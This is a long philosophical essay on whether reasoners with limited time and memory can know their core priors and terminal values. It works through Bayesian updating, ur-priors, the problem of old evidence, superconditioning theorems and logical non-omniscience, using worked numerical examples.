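# Whether Bounded Reasoners Can Know Their Core Priors and Terminal Values

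## The question and the ideal it is measured against

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree. Its ideally rational agent starts with one set of degrees of belief, called its prior, and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Decision theory adds a single scale of how good each outcome would be, which reflects the agent's terminal values, the things it values for their own sake. Everything else the agent believes and wants follows from these two starting points and what it has observed.

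People also apply these terms to themselves. Someone who doubts a surprising study may say that it conflicts with "my priors". Two people arguing about a law may give up because they "ultimately value different things". These speakers assume that something underlies their other beliefs or wants, and that they know what it is. But human beings reason in stages, with little time and poor memories, and evolution and upbringing shaped their minds before they did any reasoning. It is an open question whether such a reasoner has core priors (assumptions that underlie her other beliefs and did not result from earlier evidence or reasoning) or terminal values. If she does, it is also unclear whether she could find out what they are.

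### One prior, one utility function

The ideal agent works with a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. It gives each a credence, a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The credences add up to 1, and the credence in any proposition is the sum over the possibilities in which that proposition holds. This requirement is known as probabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept it together with one rule about change, conditionalization. An agent that learns E, and nothing else, drops every possibility incompatible with E to zero and then scales up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. The new credence in a hypothesis H is the old credence in H given E:

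P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The right-hand form is Bayes' theorem. The probabilities of all the remaining possibilities are multiplied by the same factor, so an agent that was twice as confident in one of them as in another stays twice as confident.

A coin is either fair or weighted so that it lands heads 80% of the time. The agent starts with a prior of 0.1 that the coin is weighted, then sees one toss land heads.

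| Possibility | Before the throw | Tails ruled out | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, heads | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.151 |
| Weighted, tails | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair, heads | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.849 |
| Fair, tails | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The surviving credences add up to 0.53, so the posterior, the credence after taking the throw into account, is 0.08 divided by 0.53, or 0.151. It becomes the prior for the next throw, and a second heads raises it to 0.221. *Sequential Bayesian Updating*, a page of course notes, continues the calculation, which gives 0.538 after five heads in a row and 0.924 after ten. An agent that learned of all ten throws at once would also arrive at 0.924.

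So "prior" is a relative term. The figure 0.151 is a posterior with respect to the first throw and a prior with respect to the second. A core prior would have to come before any evidence, and most of what people call their priors comes much later. Someone who expects a surprising study to fail to replicate, for instance, usually does so because they have read about other studies.

A reasoner's conclusions can depend heavily on her priors. Suppose an observer has seen a hundred ravens, all black. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the two rules do not settle whether she should now be more confident that the next one will be black. With some coherent priors her credence rises, and with others it stays the same or even falls. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, which means roughly that credence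 should be spread evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise. If the subjective Bayesians are right, two people can see the same birds, make no mistake, and still disagree solely because their priors differ. This is why citing "my priors" can seem like a respectable way to end an argument.

Choice requires a second ingredient, a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

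EU(A) = Σ P(outcome given A) × U(outcome)

The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry and unburdened 10. With a 0.6 chance of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep their order, but leaving the umbrella would be worth 4.4 and taking it only 4. To choose under uncertainty, the agent therefore needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as how they rank.

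### Means and ends

The walker values the umbrella only as a way to stay dry. If the chance of rain falls to 0.4, with the other figures unchanged, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 6 and taking it is worth 5. The walker then no longer wants to take it, but cares about staying dry exactly as much as before. An instrumental value is something valued for what it brings about, as the umbrella is here. A terminal value is something valued for its own sake, even if it is also valued for what it brings about.

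Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, gives an everyday chain of reasons. A man puts his car keys in his pocket because he wants to open the car, he wants to open the car in order to drive to the supermarket, and he wants to go to the supermarket because it sells chocolate. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, and the keys come out of the pocket again. Every link lost its point at once, because each had borrowed its value from the next. The wish for chocolate survives, and he orders a chocolate pizza. (Whether chocolate is really the end of the chain, or only the pleasure of eating it, is a harder matter.)

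Yudkowsky observes that people handle the distinction between terminal and instrumental values well when planning but badly when talking about it. English uses the same "want" for "I want to give my sister penicillin" and "I want to save my sister's life". The ideal agent cannot confuse the two. Its terminal values are part of its utility function, while its instrumental values also depend on the probabilities that link acts to outcomes, so they change when its beliefs about the facts change. Suppose a brother who reasons this way assigns utility 1 to his sister's survival and 0 to her death, and believes her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug are then 0.9 and 0.3. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, but his utility function would not change.

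The same distinction applies to disagreements. Suppose one person says that banning guns would reduce crime, and another says it would increase crime. Both think crime is bad but disagree about what causes it, so evidence could in principle settle the matter. Yudkowsky complains that people in this position often conclude that their opponents must have monstrous values. He thinks other disputes, such as the one over female circumcision, are about ends. The claim that two people ultimately value different things can therefore be false.

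### Reasoners with limits

A bounded reasoner has limited time, memory and concepts, and does not see all the consequences of what she believes. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, compares the limits on thought with the limits on bodily action. Nobody can lift a five-ton boulder by hand, so nobody has a duty to. A person could walk from Oxford to London, but it may be irrational to do so when there is a train. Similarly, some calculations are impossible for us, and many more are possible but may be irrational to carry out. People therefore rely on heuristics, most of which use only part of the available evidence or draw only some of the inferences it supports. Thorstad argues that this is often rational.

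For contrast, he cites the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, who pictures ideal rationality as an angel inside the thinker's head. The angel knows every fact about the thinker's mental states and does whatever calculations she needs, so it would know her prior and her utilities without having to look for them. Because self-knowledge is built into this ideal, one cannot assume that real people have it too.

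Every human fails to meet one demand of the ideal, which is to be certain of every logical truth. A logical truth holds in all possibilities, and a probabilistic agent's credences in all possibilities add up to 1, so the agent must be certain of it. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, setting out the objection that the Bayesian norms ask too much, gives "all human beings" as the counterexamples. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, considers a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and now meets Peirce's Law, (((p → q) → p) → p). The law is true whatever p and q are, but that is hard to see at a glance. The student starts out unsure and grows more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true, which doesn't look irrational. Experienced logicians face the same problem with longer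 formulas, because the number of rows doubles with every added letter, and a formula with thirty letters has more than a billion rows. There are infinitely many logical truths, and nobody checks more than a few.

Bayesians ask for omniscience partly because, Pettigrew explains, they first applied their theory to cases like the coin, where anyone who understands the set-up can see the logical relations. The more important reason is an argument about betting. Suppose the student has credence 0.2 that Peirce's Law is false. On the usual assumption about how credences and bets connect, she should be willing to pay $15 for a ticket that pays $100 if the law is false. Because Peirce's Law is a logical truth, the ticket can never pay, and she is certain to lose her $15. According to the argument, credences that expose her to a guaranteed loss are irrational.

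Pettigrew answers with an idea from Ian Hacking. The student's loss is guaranteed only across the logically possible worlds, and she has not yet ruled out all the impossible ones. As far as she knows, the ticket might pay, and it is unreasonable to fault her for lacking the result of a calculation she has not done. Pettigrew still requires logical omniscience of agents with no limits on computation or storage. Other Bayesians defend the original demand as an ideal of how credences ought to fit together, which people can approach without reaching. Both positions seem tenable. But an ideal of how a person's credences and wants ought to fit together is not evidence that her actual credences come from a single prior or that her actual wants come from a single utility function.

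### Existence, uniqueness and access

Doubts about core priors and terminal values tend to run three questions together. Existence is the question whether a bounded reasoner has such things at all. Uniqueness is the question whether the facts about her, including what she believes and what she would choose, single out one set. Access is the question whether she can tell what they are. (Uniqueness in this sense is separate from the quarrel over how many priors rationality permits. A person could have exactly one prior even if a thousand others would have been equally permissible.)

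A person can lack a utility function simply because her preferences have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether an agent should be able to compare two additional people becoming literate with two additional people reaching the age of sixty. Plenty of thoughtful people would have no view, which is different from finding the two equally good. For a finite set of options, a utility function that represents someone's preferences exists if and only if those preferences are complete, meaning that they cover every pair, and transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Most decision theorists require only that a person be able to fill her gaps without contradiction, but if she could fill this one either way, she doesn't yet hold either view.

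A prior can also fail to exist in a less obvious way. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* considers a subject who makes a mistake in updating and then receives more evidence. In the coin example, such a subject might start at 0.1, see heads, and move to 0.3 instead of 0.151. If she then sees a second heads and updates correctly, she moves from 0.3 to 0.407, when two heads should have left her at 0.221. A prior of about 0.21 would yield 0.407 after two heads, but she started at 0.1 and never held 0.21. No number is both where she began and what her belief now rests on, and philosophers disagree about which candidate counts as her prior. Real people often make such mistakes and keep no record of them.

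The *Decision Theory* entry illustrates uniqueness with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff fit these preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5. The choice between these scales is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Less comfortably, the same preferences fit both someone for whom the three cities range from living hell to a dream come true and someone for whom they range from bad to quite bad. Preferences alone, even a complete set of them, therefore leave open how much anything matters to her in absolute terms. They also don't support the claim, often made when an argument reaches a basic disagreement, that one side simply cares more.

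A reasoner may be unable to identify her core priors or terminal values even when there is a single right answer about what they are. A supporter of a gun ban may sincerely say that what she ultimately wants is less crime. If asked whether she would still want it if it made nobody safer or happier, she may notice that reducing crime was never her final goal. Yudkowsky holds that "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" do not feel different from the inside, and that the mind probably does not store the whole history of how it came to hold its values. The same problem can arise with priors. In the coin example, someone who remembers that her credence is 0.924 but has forgotten how many throws she saw cannot tell whether she started at 0.1 and saw ten heads or started at 0.538 and saw five, even though she did start at a specific credence.

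These questions are easy to confuse. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on a site for AI alignment research, cautions that nobody knows how far the concept applies to organic entities. The entry's revision history also contains the unqualified statement that humans cannot fully introspect their terminal values, which implies that humans have some. The difference matters in practice because a person who has terminal values but cannot see them has reason to look harder, whereas a person who has none will not find any by looking harder and may settle on something she made up during the search.

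## What "my prior" could refer to

The subject who updated wrongly on the coin might call either of two numbers her prior: 0.1, where she started, or about 0.21, which would justify her later credences. Meacham discusses proposals of both kinds under the name of ur-priors. An ur-prior is a function that, combined with a person's total evidence, yields the credences she should have:

credence in H now = ur-prior of H, given her present evidence

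Ordinary conditionalization updates yesterday's credences, whereas this rule updates the ur-prior every time, using only the evidence she has now. Suppose she learns that a fair coin landed heads and later forgets the result. Under conditionalization, a credence of 1 can never fall, so she would have to stay certain of something she can't remember. Under this rule, if her ur-prior for heads is 0.5, her credence returns to 0.5 once she forgets.

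Philosophers have proposed rules like this since the 1950s, but they have meant different things by the ur-prior. It could be the credences the person started with, any function that fits her credences and evidence over time, or the evidential standards she holds now. She could know one of these without knowing the others.

### The credences a person started with

If a person's prior is her initial credence function, it is a historical fact about her, like her weight at birth. But her history may not contain a suitable starting point. A newborn has no opinion about whether interest rates affect inflation, because she has no concept of either. Her earliest opinions may also be incoherent. Suppose a small child has credence 0.7 that the dog is behind the door and 0.5 that it isn't. These add up to 1.2, so they are not probabilities, and the usual definition of conditional probability doesn't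 apply to them. Meacham points out that the simplest version of the initial-credence rule then puts no constraint on what she believes later. The rule also doesn't constrain the beliefs of an immortal who has always existed and so never had a first credence.

A more demanding version replaces the child's credences with the rational function closest to them. But there are several ways to measure closeness. Subtracting 0.1 from each of her credences gives 0.6 and 0.4, while shrinking both by the same factor gives 0.583 and 0.417. Meacham counts the missing measure as a gap in the theory. He also finds that if two rational functions fit her equally well, every natural way of writing the rule either lets her switch back and forth between them, gives her no guidance once she has made a mistake, or favours one of them for no apparent reason. And if she had no initial credences at all, every rational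 function fits her equally well, so the rule still applies to her but there is nothing about her in particular to discover.

A subject's first credences might be perfectly coherent and still depend on evidence. Meacham imagines a robot that is switched on with some fact already programmed into its memory, so its initial credences take that fact into account. If someone later deletes the memory, the initial-credence rule still requires the robot to be as confident of the fact as before, which seems wrong. So initial credences aren't always a core prior in the sense of an assumption that doesn't result from evidence.

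### Any function that fits

On the functional account, a person's ur-prior is any function that, when combined with her evidence at each time, returns her actual credences at that time. Nobody needs to have held it, at a first moment or at any other time. Knowing it would mean knowing a mathematical fact about the pattern of her opinions, which an observer with a complete record of her evidence and credences could in principle work out without asking her anything.

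The subject who made a mistake about the coin has no ur-prior on this account, because neither 0.1 nor 0.21 fits her credences at every time. Everyone makes mistakes, and a single one is enough to leave a person without any function that fits her credences over her whole life.

On the functional account, even a person who always updates correctly may have more than one prior. Meacham considers a subject who has had some proposition E as evidence, and been certain of it, at every moment of her existence. Suppose E is the proposition that there are physical objects. One function might give E a probability of 0.9 before any evidence, and another might give it 0.01. Conditionalizing on E raises both to 1, and with suitable values elsewhere, both functions yield exactly the credences she has always had. Any starting value above 0 would work. There may therefore be no answer to how probable such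 a conviction was before the evidence. This is a problem for anyone looking for core priors, because convictions that have never wavered are natural candidates for them.

If the subject lost all her evidence through amnesia and her credence in E fell to 0.5, then 0.5 would be the only value that fits. But most people never have an experience that singles out one value like this. The account also requires a function to fit at all times, including future ones, so which functions fit a person depends partly on credences she hasn't formed yet.

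### Present evidential standards

Meacham's remaining option treats a person's prior as her evidential standards, which are, roughly, what she finds plausible apart from any evidence, or how she is committed to responding to evidence. These standards depend only on her present mental state, so she does not need to remember her childhood or reconstruct her whole history to discover them.

She does need to know which part of her mental state to examine. Meacham lists several candidates. Her standards might be her dispositions to adopt particular credences given various bodies of evidence. They might also be her beliefs about which credences she ought to adopt, her intentions, or some further attitude that cannot be explained in other terms. These can differ within one person. For example, a doctor may believe that a single striking case deserves little weight but change her prescriptions whenever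 she sees one. She can probably report her standards by thinking about the question if they are normative beliefs, but she might learn more from her prescription records if they are dispositions.

Each candidate has problems. If a person's prior is simply whatever produces the credences she is disposed to form, then telling her to follow it is telling her to believe what she is disposed to believe. Meacham avoids this by requiring her to follow the closest rational approximation to her dispositions, but that brings back the problem of measuring closeness. Normative beliefs may be too sparse to make up a probability function. Many people have only a few unsystematic maxims about evidence, such as that eyewitnesses are unreliable and large samples are better than small ones. When a person is merely unsure what credence the evidence warrants, Meacham suggests averaging. If she thinks it equally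 likely that the evidence warrants 0.2 or 0.6, her standards give 0.4.

Standards can also change. Suppose a physicist has two theories that fit all the available data, one simpler and the other unifying more phenomena. At thirty, she cares most about simplicity and gives the simpler theory a credence of 0.7. At fifty, she cares more about unification and lowers that credence to 0.4, although she has no new data. This violates conditionalization, which allows credences to change only when the evidence does. The initial-credence and functional accounts also rule it out, because they require the same function throughout her life. On the standards account, she has replaced one ur-prior with another, which may have been reasonable, and her prior for the simpler theory is now the 0.4 she acquired in middle age.

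Meacham thinks the standards account, with the requirement of rationality added, is the most promising of the versions he considers, because it can handle all the complaints he raises against conditionalization. That is a reason to use such a function when working out what a person ought to believe, but it is much weaker support for the idea that her mind contains one. Some philosophers hold that each body of evidence permits exactly one rational state of opinion. If they are right, the rational ur-prior is the same for everybody, and a person looking for it should study evidence and probability and need not examine her own psychology.

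### Why a prior nobody held may be needed

Why should anyone want a prior that no one ever held? One reason comes from a puzzle about evidence that people already have. According to the standard Bayesian definition, as Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, states it, evidence E confirms a theory T for a person if and only if her probability for T given E is higher than her probability for T:

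P(T | E) > P(T)

Suppose she is already certain of E. Then P(E) is 1, conditionalizing on E changes nothing, and the two sides are equal. By this definition, nothing she already knows can support any theory. But known facts do support theories. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newtonian theory did not explain, and Einstein took the shift as strong support for general relativity. Meacham calls this the synchronic problem of old evidence. It concerns a person at a single time who knows the fact, understands the theory and isn't learning anything. Discovering that a theory entails a known fact raises a separate problem, about how thinking alone should change belief.

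A natural reply is to use the credences she had before she learned E, but this makes support depend on the order in which she learned things. For example, someone tosses two fair coins, and the hypothesis is that at least one landed heads. The observer's credence in it is 0.75. It rises to 1 when she learns that the first coin landed heads, so learning that the second did too cannot raise it further. On this view, the first fact supports the hypothesis and the second does not, and the verdict would reverse if she had learned them in the other order. Yet both facts plainly support it. A more careful version starts with the credences she held before she had any relevant evidence and adds only the background information that the question assumes. This removes the dependence on order, but it does not apply to someone who has had the evidence from the start.

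Another reply is to ask what her credences would be if she didn't know E. Maher (1996) gives a counterexample in *Subjective and Objective Confirmation*. Mr. Schreiber writes popular novels and wants them to be important contributions to literature. He takes their popularity as evidence that they are. He also knows that unpopular serious novelists tend to console themselves by thinking that public taste is too depraved for anything of value to sell. He considers this a rationalization, but knows he would believe it too if he didn't know his own books were popular. In that situation, popularity would not raise his credence that a novelist's work is important. The counterfactual analysis therefore implies that his popularity is not evidence of importance for him now. But he does judge it to be evidence, and he regards the opinion he would otherwise have had as irrational.

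The example shows that someone who tries to find her prior by asking "What would I think if I didn't know this?" may get an accurate answer that describes a worse reasoner than she is now. An ur-prior avoids this problem because it need not match any opinion she has held or would hold. Suppose Schreiber's present standards, with his own sales set aside, give a probability of 0.2 that his work is important, and make popularity 50% likely if it is important and 10% likely if it isn't. The probability of importance given popularity is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.08), or about 0.56. Popularity therefore supports importance by these standards, even if he never held a credence of 0.2 and reasoned this way.

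But the choice of function now matters a lot. Huber, in *Degrees of Belief as Basis for Scientific Reasoning*, observes that if a person's first credences are arbitrary, they can be chosen to produce more or less any degree of confirmation. Suppose a theory entails E, and her first credence in the theory was 0.1. Learning E raises that credence to 0.5 if her first credence in E was 0.2, but only to 0.125 if it was 0.8. Bayesians often reply that such differences wash out as evidence accumulates. Huber notes that this reply doesn't help here, because the measure of support refers back to the first credences however much evidence has come in since. Maher concludes that analyses of confirmation in terms of subjective probability are irremediably flawed. Whether or not he is right, Schreiber may be making a judgement about evidence for the first time when he states how popularity bears on importance,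 and the puzzle doesn't require him to be reporting a prior he already had.

### What a change of belief implies about the prior

Perhaps a person's actual changes of opinion could narrow down her prior, but she often can't say what she learned. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, describe a listener who knows that a Shakespeare recording on the radio is by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. After hearing it, he thinks it was probably Olivier because he more or less recognized the voice, but he can't list the features that persuaded him. They call the demand for such a list "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process".

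They ask when a shift like this could nevertheless have come from conditionalizing on some proposition, even one that the listener has no words for. Their theorem on this point is now known as the superconditioning theorem. Let P be the credences before the shift and P′ the credences after it. The shift can be represented as conditionalization if and only if there is some number B such that, for every possibility w,

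P′(w) ≤ B × P(w)

With finitely many possibilities, such a number exists exactly when nothing rises from zero. Any possibility that has positive probability afterwards must have had some beforehand. (With infinitely many, a shift can also fail because the ratio of new to old credence grows without limit.)

Suppose a person's credences in three possibilities change from P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to P′ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and she has no proposition in mind that would explain the change. The third credence grows by the largest factor, 2.5, so B can be 2.5. The proof constructs a new proposition E with probability 1/2.5, or 0.4, and splits each possibility into a part where E is true and a part where it is false. The part where E is true gets 0.4 times the new credence, and the other part gets the rest of the old credence.

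| Possibility | With E | Without E | Old credence | Credence given E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

Ignoring E gives the old credences. Conditionalizing on E means dividing the "With E" column by 0.4, which gives the new ones. This would have been impossible if the third possibility had started at 0, because no rescaling turns 0 into 0.5. The probability of E can be at most 0.4, but any smaller positive number would also work if the table were split accordingly.

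We can infer very little about a person's prior from her present credences. By the theorem, someone whose credences are now (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) could have started with any prior that gave all three possibilities some chance, even (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and reached her present credences by learning something. Those credences rule out only priors that gave zero to a possibility she now takes seriously.

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, gets a stronger constraint by considering all the opinions she might have ended up with. Before the radio programme, the listener could have come to favour Olivier or to favour Gielgud. Huttegger proves that the prior and the whole set of possible posteriors can come from conditionalization on a set of mutually exclusive propositions, one of which must be true, if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors:

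P(w) = B₁P₁(w) + B₂P₂(w) + … + BₙPₙ(w)

Each weight is the probability of the corresponding proposition, and the weights add up to 1. Huttegger treats this as a general form of the reflection principle, the idea that a person's present credence should be an average of the credences she may come to have.

In the example, suppose the two possible results were (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3, 0). Averaging them with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gives exactly her present (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the set is representable. Now suppose the second result was (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) instead. Nothing rises from zero in either result, so each shift passes the earlier test on its own. But the third possibility is at least 0.4 in both results, so no average of them can equal her present 0.2. She would become more confident in the third possibility whatever happened. Someone who can only be moved in one direction isn't responding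 to evidence, and the theorem excludes cases like this.

Someone trying to recover a forgotten prior can use this result to narrow it down, because the prior has to lie somewhere between the possible posteriors. If these were (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3, 0), the prior gave the second possibility exactly 0.3 and the third somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The theorem does not determine how much weight each posterior gets. Equal weights would make the prior (0.45, 0.3, 0.25), and weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would make it (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). She would also need to know which opinions she might have formed if things had gone differently, and at best she remembers only the one she did form.

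Huttegger extends the result to opinions at two different times, which bears on whether a single prior could underlie all the opinions a person holds over her life. Almost any opinions she actually held are compatible with a single prior. She may be certain of something on Monday and certain of its opposite on Tuesday, provided that the prior gave both some chance and she had lost Monday's evidence by then. We can again learn more from the opinions she could have formed. Suppose that, depending on what she found out, her credence that a bridge is safe was going to be 0.7 or 0.9 on Monday, and 0.1 or 0.3 on Tuesday. Her prior credence would have to be an average of Monday's two figures, which lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and also an average of Tuesday's, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so no single prior underlies both. The physicist who changed her standards might show a pattern like this, if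 anyone could observe the opinions she would have formed as well as the ones she did.

Passing the test doesn't show that a shift was reasonable, since a shift caused by a drug or a blow to the head could also pass. Huttegger acknowledges that the propositions in the construction may be mere mathematical artefacts. He gives the example of an agent who will end up in one of two states of opinion, and in either state will be 90% confident that she is in the other. Something is clearly wrong with her, but a prior that gives each state 0.5 is an average of the two, so the theorem represents her as having learned something. Huttegger therefore takes passing the test to be, at most, necessary for rational learning.

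### Reasoning backwards from present belief

If a person does know what her evidence was and how strongly it bore on the question, she can calculate backwards. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and Bayes' theorem becomes a simple multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. If the evidence favoured the hypothesis 4 to 1, the odds beforehand were 1 to 1, so the prior was 0.5. If it favoured the hypothesis 16 to 1, the odds beforehand were 1 to 4, so the prior was 0.2.

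The prior that would justify a person's present credence may depend on something she has never considered. Suppose two newspapers report a rumour, and each report on its own favours it 4 to 1. Together they favour it 16 to 1 if the papers worked independently, but only 4 to 1 if one copied the other. A reader with a credence of 0.8 who doesn't know whether the papers worked independently can't tell whether a prior of 0.2 or 0.5 would justify that credence. Calculating her actual prior this way also assumes that she updated correctly. If she treated copied reports as independent, she started at 0.2, but the prior that would justify her present credence is 0.5.

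The strength of the evidence can be part of what the person is trying to discover. In the weighted coin example, the hypotheses fix the likelihood ratio for each heads at 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. For most hypotheses, though, the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis is another of her credences, and it belongs to her prior as much as the number she is solving for.

She also has to know what her evidence is. Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, examines attempts to justify the ur-prior rule on the ground that it makes credences accurate. He argues that they must assume it is rational for an agent to be certain, before any experience, that she will always have perfect introspective access to her evidence. A person who has forgotten most of what she has read lacks that access, so she can't do the subtraction.

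The statistician I. J. Good suggested estimating a prior from imagined evidence, a method he called the device of imaginary results. The physicist E. T. Jaynes adopted it in his textbook on probability, and *I need help*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, describes it. It is meant for hypotheses that a person finds very improbable or almost certain, where she has no sense of whether her credence is one in a thousand or one in a million. She imagines a series of results that would leave her in doubt, with a credence of about 0.5, and then works backwards to her prior.

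Jaynes's example is Mr. Smith, who claims to use extrasensory perception to guess what number someone has written down. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 10, cheating is impossible, and the power, if it exists, never fails. Each correct guess is then ten times more likely if Smith has the power than if he is guessing at random. A sceptic who thinks she would be at 50-50 after four correct guesses in a row must now have odds of 1 to 10,000 that he has the power. If she decides it would take five, the odds are 1 to 100,000. She may find it hard to choose between four and five, and the choice changes her prior odds by a factor of ten. But the exercise can still show her that her credence is far below 1 in 100, which she might not have been able to say before.

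Most hypotheses do not come with such convenient probabilities. Jaynes asks his readers to measure their belief that Julius Caesar existed, and the person who started the thread got stuck on this exercise. He imagined that archaeologists had found a burial place for the Roman emperors without Caesar's crypt, and that reliable Arab historians had written about Rome without mentioning Caesar. He had to consult Wikipedia to get a rough figure of 2 in 350 for the missing crypt, based on rulers whose bodies had been removed from their graves. He had no idea how to find a number for the historians' silence. One commenter pointed out that if Caesar was invented, somebody forged a great many records of him, and a forger that thorough might well have built a crypt too. How much the missing crypt should change one's belief in Caesar's existence therefore depends on what else one takes as given.

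Another comment raised base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how probable something was at the outset. A person prone to it will imagine being won over too early. She will say that three correct guesses would leave her unsure whether telepathy is real, when she should still disbelieve it, and so she will overestimate her prior for telepathy. Even a flawless answer would give her current credence, which already reflects years of real evidence about things like Roman history or conjuring tricks. That credence is a prior only relative to the imaginary evidence.

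Statisticians face a practical version of the problem when they elicit priors by questioning experts and expressing the experts' opinions as probabilities. If an expert answers before the data come in, statisticians can at least check how good her answers were. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the usual standard. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which she gives a probability of 30% actually happen. A weather forecaster who makes predictions every day soon has a record to check. Dawid also proves that a coherent Bayesian always expects to be well calibrated, whatever her prior, so an expert's confidence in her own numbers is poor evidence that they are good. A good record shows that her probabilities match how often events happen, but not that she held those probabilities before the statistician asked.

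Asking someone for her prior after she has seen the evidence is harder. Diaconis and Zabell describe someone who has assigned probabilities to the results of three operations using a new surgical procedure, and then hears from a colleague that another hospital has done the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. She could disregard the report for a moment, work out the joint probabilities she would have given to such a report and the results of the three operations, and then conditionalize. They warn that this can be extremely difficult psychologically. They add that it is no simpler in principle than choosing new probabilities directly, because each joint probability she has to supply settles one of the new probabilities. A person could therefore decide what she believes now and, without noticing, pick a prior that leads to it.

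They support the warning with experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues in the 1970s. People who had learned how an event turned out overstated how probable they would have thought that outcome beforehand. An expert with the same tendency, whose probability for a hypothesis rose from 0.2 to 0.8, might sincerely report that she began at 0.5. She would then conclude that the evidence favoured the hypothesis 4 to 1, when it had multiplied her odds by 16.

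## How thinking changes beliefs without new observations

People in the radio and surgery examples change their minds after hearing something, but people can also do so just by thinking. A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes may go from doubting a sacrifice to being sure that it wins, although no piece has moved. When someone makes an observation, their credence before it is the prior and their credence after it is the posterior. Ten minutes of thought can contain dozens of small changes in credence, so it is harder to say which credence is the prior and which is the posterior.

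### The cost of working something out

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, described a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows logically from things she already knows about circles, so under the standard theory she should put all her money on the correct one. She would have to compute it to comply, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory to account for the effort of thinking, but he suspected that this would lead to paradox, because deciding whether to calculate also takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) recounts the exchange that followed.

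The problem is that coherence requires logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of any true claim about a digit of pi as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Pettigrew's defence of the logic student used an idea from *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, Hacking's reply to Savage in the same journal issue. Hacking proposed that someone must be certain of a logical truth only if they know it is one. The gambler may then give each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1 until she works out the answer. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays $10 if the digit is a 7. At a credence of 0.1, the ticket is worth $1 to her, so she should decline it. If she calculates first, she has a 10% chance of finding a 7 and gaining $8. The calculation is therefore worth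 80 cents to her, and she should do it only if it costs less than that.

Hacking was not worried about Savage's regress. If a scientist spends ten minutes deciding to run a simulation instead of an exact calculation, and the simulation then takes hours, she can safely ignore the ten minutes. Icard agrees about this case but points out that deciding how to think may not always take so little time or effort.

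The gambler's 0.1 is an example of what I. J. Good called a dynamic probability, one that can change through calculation alone. For Icard, the "prior" in such a process is an unreflective guess, and the "posterior" is the person's opinion after she has applied what she already knew to the question. A driver choosing between two highways may begin with no preference, then remember some roadworks, think about Friday traffic, and come to prefer the northern highway without observing anything new.

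He models this kind of thinking as sampling. The driver's complicated memory of the roads implies, say, a 0.7 probability that the northern highway is the better choice, but she cannot access this number directly. She can only imagine journeys one at a time, each with a 0.7 probability of favouring the northern highway, and take the fraction that favour it as her credence. Her credence is 0.5 before she imagines any journeys. If three of the first five favour the northern highway, it becomes 0.6. With five samples, there is still about a 16% chance that most of them favour the other road.

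Either of two numbers could be called her belief before she considered the matter. She started at 0.5, but in this model she would have started there whatever she knew about the roads. The 0.7 reflects her experience, but she has never held it as a credence and can only get closer to it by imagining more journeys. Icard argues that behavioural data support the idea that people sample in roughly this way. If they do, someone who gives her "gut feeling" after a few seconds may be reporting neither number.

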